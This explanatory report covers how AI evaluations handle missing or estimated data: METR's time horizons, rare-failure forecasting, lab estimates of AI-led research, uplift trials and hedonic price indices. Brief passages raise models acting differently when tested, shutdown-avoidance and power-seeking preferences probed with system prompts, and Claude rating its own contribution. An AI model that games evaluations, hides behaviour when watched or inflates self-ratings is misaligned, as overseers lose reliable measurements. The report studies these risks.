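A low overall rate of missing results can hide large gaps for individual models. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) asked 18 models to complete 112 writing tasks up to ten times each, and scored the texts for repetitive, formulaic writing. Of the 20,160 planned outputs, 232 (1.15%) were missing, all from three models. Muse Spark 1.1 lacked 140 outputs (12.5% of its total), GPT-5.6 Luna lacked 77, and GLM 5.2 lacked 15. GPT-5.6 Luna's gaps were all in workplace chat, where it lacked 29% of its outputs and had no outputs for six of the 27 tasks.

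Roongta and colleagues imputed nothing and averaged the outputs they had. This is fair only if the missing tasks would have produced similar scores. To check, they recalculated the ranking using only tasks that all 18 models had completed in full. The best and worst models stayed the same, and seven models in the middle changed rank but stayed within the ranges the paper had already given for them. Missing outputs probably matter more within a single type of writing. For example, Muse Spark had the best score for essays but no outputs for five of the 27 essay tasks.

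Other evaluators fill such gaps. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small selection of prompts can reproduce the scores of 18 models on 35 benchmarks. They report that 47,521 of about 1.1 million results (4.29%) were missing. For the models they used to tune their method, a program predicted the missing results from the other results. For the models they held back for testing, they filled the gaps with each model's average. They judge the small selection against full scores that include these averages, which are too high if the missing prompts were unusually hard.

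## Estimated task lengths in METR's time horizon

METR runs AI agents on its tasks itself, so the AI results behind its time horizons are mostly observed. But for many tasks, METR has no reliable record of how long a person takes, so it uses an expert's estimate as the task length.

### From test runs to a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the people METR pays typically make about four timed attempts at each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Times of 2, 4 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours, while an ordinary average would give about 4.7, because a very slow attempt has less influence on the geometric mean.

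An agent then attempts the same task six to eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each agent:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The curve has the same shape as those in item response theory, but it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the results.

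METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

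Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is 4 × 0.25 = 1 hour, and its predicted success rate on a 16-hour task is 20%. Real slopes can be shallower. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

These figures refer to human working time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR points out.

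Because the horizon is a point on a fitted curve, results on very short tasks can move it. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Conversely, METR (2026) warned in January that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on tasks it usually fails.

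More runs of the same tasks would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent would pass all or fail all of its runs of a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. Agents usually either can do a task or can't, so a seventh run adds less information than a new task with a well-measured length.

### Where METR relies on estimates

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used before its November 2026 update, has 228 tasks. For 29% of them, Nguyen and Fithian report, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the other 26. Together these figures give the approximate split:

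| Task length | Tasks | Tasks with an estimated length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 197 | About 40 | About 20% |
| 8 hours or more | 31 | 26 | 84% |
| All | 228 | About 66 | 29% |

The overall share of 29% understates the problem for frontier models. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes fails nearly all the long tasks, so errors in their lengths hardly affect its result. But those tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50% for an agent with a horizon of 12 hours.

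The previous version of the suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, six of them with timed human results. The new suite has more than twice as many long tasks, but one fewer with timed results. The additional tasks still made the results more precise by METR's usual measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the horizon. But METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs from its data while keeping each task's length fixed, so it treats estimated lengths as exact.

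Soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) made the same point about guessed lengths in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She did not take the 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because people had timed fewer of the long tasks. Its 95% interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Some lengths are missing because METR never had anyone attempt the task, and others because everyone who tried failed. METR also takes some lengths from quality-assurance tests, which are observed times but do not come from the standard procedure. If the 29% includes any of these, the share based only on expert judgement is slightly lower.

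### How far off the lengths may be

In March 2026, METR analysed the errors in its task lengths. It measured the noise in human times by comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task, and the noise in estimates by using tasks that were first estimated and later timed. It found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 30.

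The two kinds of length look similar on this measure, but averaging several people's times can reduce the error. METR describes the errors on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging four successful attempts halves the standard deviation from 0.78 to 0.39, which puts 80% of lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. The error in an estimate has roughly seven times the variance of the error in that average.

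Random errors in task lengths can bias the horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated. If a task that takes 8 hours is recorded as taking 24, an agent that passes it seems able to do 24-hour work. This tends to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Underestimated lengths tend to lower the 80% horizon, because an agent that fails a long task recorded as short seems to have failed at easy work.

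METR's simplest check was to lower every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8 hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which METR took as a sign that wildly exaggerated lengths were not producing the long horizons. This is somewhat reassuring, but when no task is longer than 8 hours, a horizon above 8 hours is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

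### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR's second check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the task lengths, but METR can add more and see what happens:

1. It multiplies the task lengths by random errors of the size it measured, with larger errors for estimates than for averages of several human times.
2. It creates 200 such datasets for each level of added noise and recalculates the horizon in each.
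3. It fits a curve to the results, horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(*bλ*), where *λ* is the added noise variance as a multiple of the variance already there.
4. It extends the curve back to *λ* = −1, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by e^(−*b*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The corresponding value of *b* is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57%. METR judges overall that a correction could lower frontier horizons by about 30%, but that anything from 0% to 60% is possible. The range is so wide partly because, in the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

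SIMEX also brought the estimates from different curves closer together. When METR gave all agents the same slope, which predicted unseen results better than separate slopes, SIMEX changed the estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Two other curves gave about 7 hours after correction. This agreement makes a figure near 7 or 8 hours more plausible than the original 12, although all the curves rely on the same task lengths and noise assumptions.

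One of those assumptions is hard to check because METR could measure its experts' errors only on tasks that someone later completed in a timed attempt, and those tasks may be easier to estimate than the ones nobody has finished. SIMEX also assumes that experts are as likely to guess too high as too low. If they consistently estimate long tasks at half their true length, the method cannot detect the bias.

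METR compared the noise with other sources of uncertainty in its horizons:

| Source of uncertainty or change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible |
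| Capping lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. The 40% drop for Claude Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. Most of the alternative estimates fall within METR's published intervals, but only because those intervals are so wide.

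### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

METR is best known for finding that time horizons grow exponentially. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, a trend that can be accurate even if every individual horizon is wrong.

The curve depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If every recorded length is twice the true one, the best-fitting *h* also doubles for every agent, and the curve fits equally well. A model with a true horizon of 1 hour then appears to have a horizon of 2 hours, and a later model with a true horizon of 4 hours appears to have one of 8. In both cases, the horizon doubles twice between the two release dates.

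ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this on METR's data by carrying the uncertainty about human times through to the horizons and the trend:

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Including uncertainty about human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Shifting human times systematically by as much as people typically differ | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
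| Including failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at METR's rate. An error of that size matters a great deal for judging whether today's models can do a full day's work, but much less for judging how fast they are improving.

The result for failed attempts also complicates the SIMEX correction. Noise in the estimated task lengths probably makes frontier horizons too long, while leaving out people who failed makes horizons too short, and the two effects are of similar size. METR leaves out failures because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length, so counting every failure as evidence of a longer task would overcorrect. It is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

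*WeirdML time horizons* is a more extreme test of the difference between level and trend. It calculates horizons for a machine-learning benchmark entirely from language models' predictions of how long people would need, with no measured human times. The author's own estimates for three tasks suggest that these predictions are far too high, yet the doubling time, about five months, is close to METR's. Overestimation by a similar factor throughout could explain this, but three tasks are too few to test that properly.

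### Errors that grow with task length

An error that changes with the length of the task can distort the trend. Suppose the recorded lengths, in minutes, are the true lengths raised to the power 1.1. A 1-minute task keeps its length, a 1-hour task becomes 90 minutes, and a 16-hour task becomes almost 32 hours. All distances on a logarithmic scale are 10% larger, so horizons seem to grow 10% faster. A true doubling time of 144 days would appear as 131 days.

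METR had this problem when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and found a shorter doubling time than on its own tasks. In a passage quoted by *The length of horizons*, METR attributed the difference to time labels that underestimated the length of easier tasks more than that of harder ones. It suspected that the labels left out the time people need to familiarise themselves.

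Leaving out a fixed amount of time has a much larger proportional effect on short tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs 30 minutes to understand a project, and two fixes then take 5 minutes and 5 hours. Labels that count only the fixes differ by a factor of 60, or 5.9 doublings. The full times, 35 minutes and 5.5 hours, differ by a factor of only 9.4, or 3.2 doublings. If the AI horizon moved from the first task to the second in two years, the doubling time would be about four months based on the labels and more than seven months based on the full times.

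The errors in METR's own suite may also grow with task length. The SIMEX correction had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but a large one for Claude Opus 4.6. If the correction is right, the errors raise Opus 4.6's horizon by about 0.65 of a doubling and barely change those of the older models. Opus 4.6 would then appear almost three months further along the trend than it should, and recent progress would look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that this has not changed the overall doubling time much, but errors in the last few points may have little effect on a trend fitted over several years.

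ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but the available data could not show whether it did. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, which would compress the top of the scale and make progress look slower. METR does report that the people it hires for software tasks have more experience than those it hires for machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more data to test for this bias.

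### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, which might not hold even if human times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results from 26 AI models by replacing the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data.

The spline is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

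To compare their method with METR's, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to some task families and predicted the results on others. Both versions of their method did better than METR's on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

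The flat stretch undermines METR's trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.996. Each ability estimate depends on a model's results on all tasks, so a local irregularity in the conversion to human time has little effect on it. METR's figures for the GPT-4 era are therefore better as measures of relative ability than as literal minutes.

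This analysis takes METR's human times as given, so it cannot test whether the estimated lengths are right. It also covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty for AI will keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again at 40 hours, a modest improvement could make a model's horizon jump from one week to several.

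### The November 2026 suite

Frontier models have since become too capable for the 1.1 suite to measure well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In the rest of the title, they warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The longest task lengths therefore still seem to depend heavily on imputation. In an appendix to the update, METR discusses difficulty estimation and baselining, its term for timing people on tasks.

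Estimates are tempting for tasks this long because four successful attempts at a 40-hour task take about 160 hours of skilled work. If METR's estimates are as noisy for such tasks as they were in the March analysis, 80% of the tasks estimated at 40 hours would take between 10 and 160 hours. Adding more tasks reduces this problem if the errors are independent. The average of 20 such estimates would then be within a factor of about 1.35 of the true average 80% of the time. More tasks would not help if experts tend to misjudge week-long projects in the same direction.

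*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the headline result that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take humans about a week, and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is longer than any task in the 1.1 suite, so the result depends on the new tasks and their lengths. The estimates could be off by a factor of two without changing the conclusion that progress is fast, because that error would shift the trend by less than four months. But it would also change the one-week result to two and a half working days or two weeks.

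METR also added tasks that require more judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers scored the results and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The researchers' scores for the evaluations are observed and do not depend on an estimate of how long the task would take a person.

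## Estimates that go beyond what was tested

Evaluators usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while its users may send billions a day. Any figure for how the model will behave at that scale is an extrapolation.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the model fails with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

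(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 conversations the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The test is therefore compatible with about 10,000 failures in 10 million similar conversations.

That is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. But the test would probably miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about ten times in 10 million, and a test of 3,000 would miss it 99.7% of the time. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million conversations, the evaluator would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

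"Similar" means the 3,000 conversations are like a random sample of the 10 million, with the same mix of topics, languages, lengths and users. The model and its safeguards must also be the same, and the model must behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test left out, such as ones that last for days, and the model fails in 10% of those. Those conversations alone would produce 10,000 failures in 10 million, and running more tests of the original kind would not reveal them.

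The bound is also higher if the 3,000 conversations are 30 variants of each of 100 scenarios. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

The bound also assumes that the grader would have noticed a failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

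### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this missing information to forecast failures that did not occur in the test. It estimates each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a query 99 times out of 100 will usually pass a single test on it, but the query's elicitation probability is 1%.

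The method works in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
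4. Extend the line to rarer queries, for example the most dangerous one in 100,000.
5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The main assumption is that the line is straight. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the line is approximately straight for high enough scores. The test set must also be large enough to include scores in that range.

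If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is one half:

| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

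A developer who looked only at the 1,000 test responses would probably see no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would include one that produces a failure about a tenth of the time. The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the measurements, though. If the second one had been 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would be about 1 in 90. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts rely on ten queries and so depend on which ones happen to be in the test.

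### How well the forecasts did

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets that represented deployment, then compared the forecast from each small set with the measurement from the larger one. For most of this work, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or of a keyword in it, which takes much less compute than sampling responses.

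The paper compares its method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The paper reports the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

| Forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | Factor of 6–7 | Factor of 2,000–11,000 |
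| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The last row matters because small risks add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

A 50-fold error is large, but the probabilities range over many powers of ten, and 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of 10. The tail method also underestimated the highest probability less often than the simpler method (34% of the time against 72%), which matters because an underestimate is usually the worse mistake in a safety decision.

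Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that was closer to real use. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But the test took at least a million responses, and a response can contain the keyword without being useful.

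The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no tested prompt had led the model to prefer the bad option, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

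All of these checks cover deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 3,000 conversations to 10 million is a factor of more than 3,000, and a service with billions of queries requires extrapolating much further. In one application, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be too high and that the error grew as they extrapolated further.

The queries in the test and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, so the similarity assumption held by design. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, so the assumption may not hold for them. A developer can learn much more from the tail method than from a count of zero failures, but the method does not help with kinds of conversation that the test left out.

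### Anthropic's estimate of research led by AI

Developers also make estimates about work that nobody set up as a test. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed.

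Separate Claude models rated the degree of automation on an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At "AI leads", the level just below full autonomy, AI can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. The raters put none of the work at full autonomy and more than 90% at "AI collaborates" or above.

The work records are observed, but the 26% is imputed because it depends on the ratings. If the raters missed 10% of the work that Claude led and wrongly rated 10% of the rest "AI leads," the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share would be (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.

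The February figure is some evidence against so many false positives. If the same raters produced it, they wrongly gave that rating to at most about 1% of the work at the time. But by August, far more work was probably close to the boundary between collaborating and leading, where rating is hardest. Claude was also rating its own contribution, and models sometimes favour their own output.

A share of "work" also depends on how tasks are weighted. Watching a training run may take many hours but involve few important decisions, while an important decision, such as choosing a research direction, may take one meeting. The same ratings can therefore give different totals depending on whether tasks count equally or are weighted by time or importance.

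Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed outside evaluators from several organisations, give them access to internal data and have them monitor measures such as this one. These evaluators could ask staff to rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then use the staff ratings to calibrate Claude's.

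Such checks will matter more if governments or companies act on the number. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could use them, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown. If restrictions depended on the number, a lab that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to choose raters that rarely conclude that AI is leading.

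### OpenAI's estimate of tasks completed by agents

OpenAI estimated success on individual tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures success. The company logs its researchers' sessions with coding agents. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate a case before deciding, judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

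The sessions are therefore observed, while the success verdicts and human times are imputed. The September post does not report how often the classifier agrees with human reviewers. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says success rates are complex to develop and validate.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result considerably. Suppose researchers gave agents 1,000 tasks of two to four hours, and the classifier could not determine the outcome of 300. A success rate of 46% on the other 700 means 322 successes. The overall rate would be 32% if all the uncertain tasks failed and 62% if they all succeeded. The published 46% is right for all tasks only if the uncertain ones succeeded about as often as the rest, and they may not have, because a task with no clear result may well be one that the researcher abandoned.

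The denominator also includes only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, and they presumably keep many tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) restates the estimate as agents completing 46% of multi-hour research jobs, which could suggest that it covers research tasks in general.

This selection also affects the trend, but it is hard to tell in which direction. If researchers have become better at recognising suitable tasks, success rates rise even if the agents have not improved. If researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length, the rates understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI has seen its researchers delegate longer and higher-level work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that, among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submit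 at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

Tasks completed with human help can also count as successes. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Those success rates are therefore not comparable with the November figures, which are for unaided work.

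### A randomised comparison on one task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that relies much less on imputation. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

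Anyone can check whether these participants succeeded by running the script and timing it, so no model is needed to grade them. Because participants were assigned at random, any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. The other group's times show how long the task takes with the other model, so nobody has to estimate that either.

METR compared two models instead of comparing AI with no AI, which had become difficult. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers were about 20% slower with AI.

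METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but came to distrust the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their results were not missing at random, and the measured benefit was probably too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

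Every participant in the new pilot has an AI model, so nobody needs to refuse to take part because they would have to work without one. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The result also comes from a single task with a clear measure of success. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

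Applying the 1.8× speed-up to research in general requires an assumption about the rest of the work. If half of a researcher's time goes to tasks with this speed-up and the other half does not change, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/1.8 = 0.78 of the original, an overall speed-up of about 1.3×.

People also change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might use AI to make 20 charts that she would never have made by hand. She saves a lot of time per chart, but the charts may add little to her research. METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, respondents reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

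| Estimate | Observed | Imputed | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of research and development | Work records and messages | Level of automation | The sample and weights represent the company's work |
| OpenAI: agents complete 46% of 2–4-hour tasks | Agent sessions | Success and human time | Uncertain tasks resemble the others |
| METR: 1.8-fold speed-up | Assigned model, working time and script runtime | Little within the trial | Other tasks and researchers would show a similar gain |

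The developers' estimates cover a wide range of real work but depend on unverified ratings. METR's result is more reliable for the task it covers but much less informative about research as a whole. A developer could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning models to some of the tasks its researchers already do and having people check the results.

### Estimating the pace of a whole lab

Even perfect ratings of individual tasks would not show how much faster a company improves its models. METR spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

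METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI assistance. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but attributing it to AI requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

Readers cannot examine much of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

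## Hedonic adjustment and changes in the test set

When a better product replaces an old one, price statisticians have to estimate what the old product would cost now or what the new one would have cost before, because neither price was observed.

Suppose a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a $1,100 model that has more memory. If buyers value the extra memory at $80, the new laptop would cost $1,020 without it. The pure price rise is therefore 2%, and the other 8 percentage points of the increase reflect the extra memory.

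Such replacements are common. Moulton and Moses (1997), in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index*, report that about 4% of the prices the BLS collected each month in 1995 were for replacement products. Over a full year, the BLS had to replace about 30% of the products it had meant to keep. The table shows the laptop under each of the five treatments that Moulton and Moses describe, with invented figures for other laptops.

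| Treatment | Assumption about the laptop | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Both models have the same quality | 10% |
| Overlap | Both were on sale in one month, the old one still at $1,000, so the $100 gap is all quality | 0% |
| Link | The old model would have risen by 1%, like other laptops | 1% |
| Class mean | It would have risen by 3%, like other laptops that a new version replaced | 3% |
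| Direct adjustment | The extra memory is worth $80 | 2% |

For direct adjustment, the BLS adds the $80 to the old price instead of subtracting it from the new one. This gives 1,100/1,080, or a rise of 1.9%.

### Two hedonic methods

The BLS sometimes learns the value of an improvement from the manufacturer, especially for cars. Hedonic adjustment estimates it from market prices, by comparing many laptops that differ in memory, processor and other characteristics. The time-dummy version fits one regression to the prices from all months:

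ln *p*ᵢₜ = *α* + Σ *β*ₖ*z*ᵢₖ + *δ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *p* is the price of laptop *i* in month *t*, each *z* is a characteristic such as gigabytes of memory, and *β* measures how much that characteristic adds to the price. The month effect *δ* shows how much prices have changed since the first month for laptops with the same characteristics, and *ε* is whatever the regression cannot explain. If *δ* is 0.02, prices at constant quality have risen about 2%.

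This regression uses only observed prices. It estimates the price change at constant quality, which is not observed, as a single number for all laptops. It assumes that an extra gigabyte adds the same percentage to the price in every month.

Hedonic imputation treats a particular product's price as the unobserved quantity, in a period when no shop sold that product. It uses a separate equation for each period. Suppose the old laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory and the new one 24, and the equations are:

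- last year: price = $840 + $10 × gigabytes
- this year: price = $884 + $9 × gigabytes

Last year's equation gives a price of $1,080 for the new laptop, so its actual price of $1,100 is a rise of 1.9%. This year's equation gives $1,028 for the old laptop, a rise of 2.8%. The two results differ because memory has become cheaper, and neither is more correct. Their geometric mean is 2.3%.

The main criticism of both methods is that they can value only the characteristics that the regression includes. If the new laptop also has a better screen worth $20, the true price rise is zero, but a regression that leaves out the screen still gives a rise of 2%. Leaving out the screen can also make the estimated rise too low. If laptops with more memory usually have better screens, the regression attributes part of the screen's value to memory and adjusts too much for a laptop that gains memory but keeps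 its old screen.

More detailed data can reduce this problem. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, Bajari, Cen and colleagues used neural networks to derive characteristics from the descriptions and photos of clothes sold by Amazon. Their models explained 80% to 90% of the variation in prices. Photos can show details that checklists record poorly, such as the cut of a shirt, but not how long the shirt will last.

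### Half of measured inflation

Measured prices rose 2.16% in 1995 for the goods and services Moulton and Moses studied, which exclude rent. Replacement products accounted for 1.09 percentage points of this, about half, although they made up only 4% of the prices. Manufacturers tend to raise prices when they introduce a new model, and retailers often discount the old one before they drop it.

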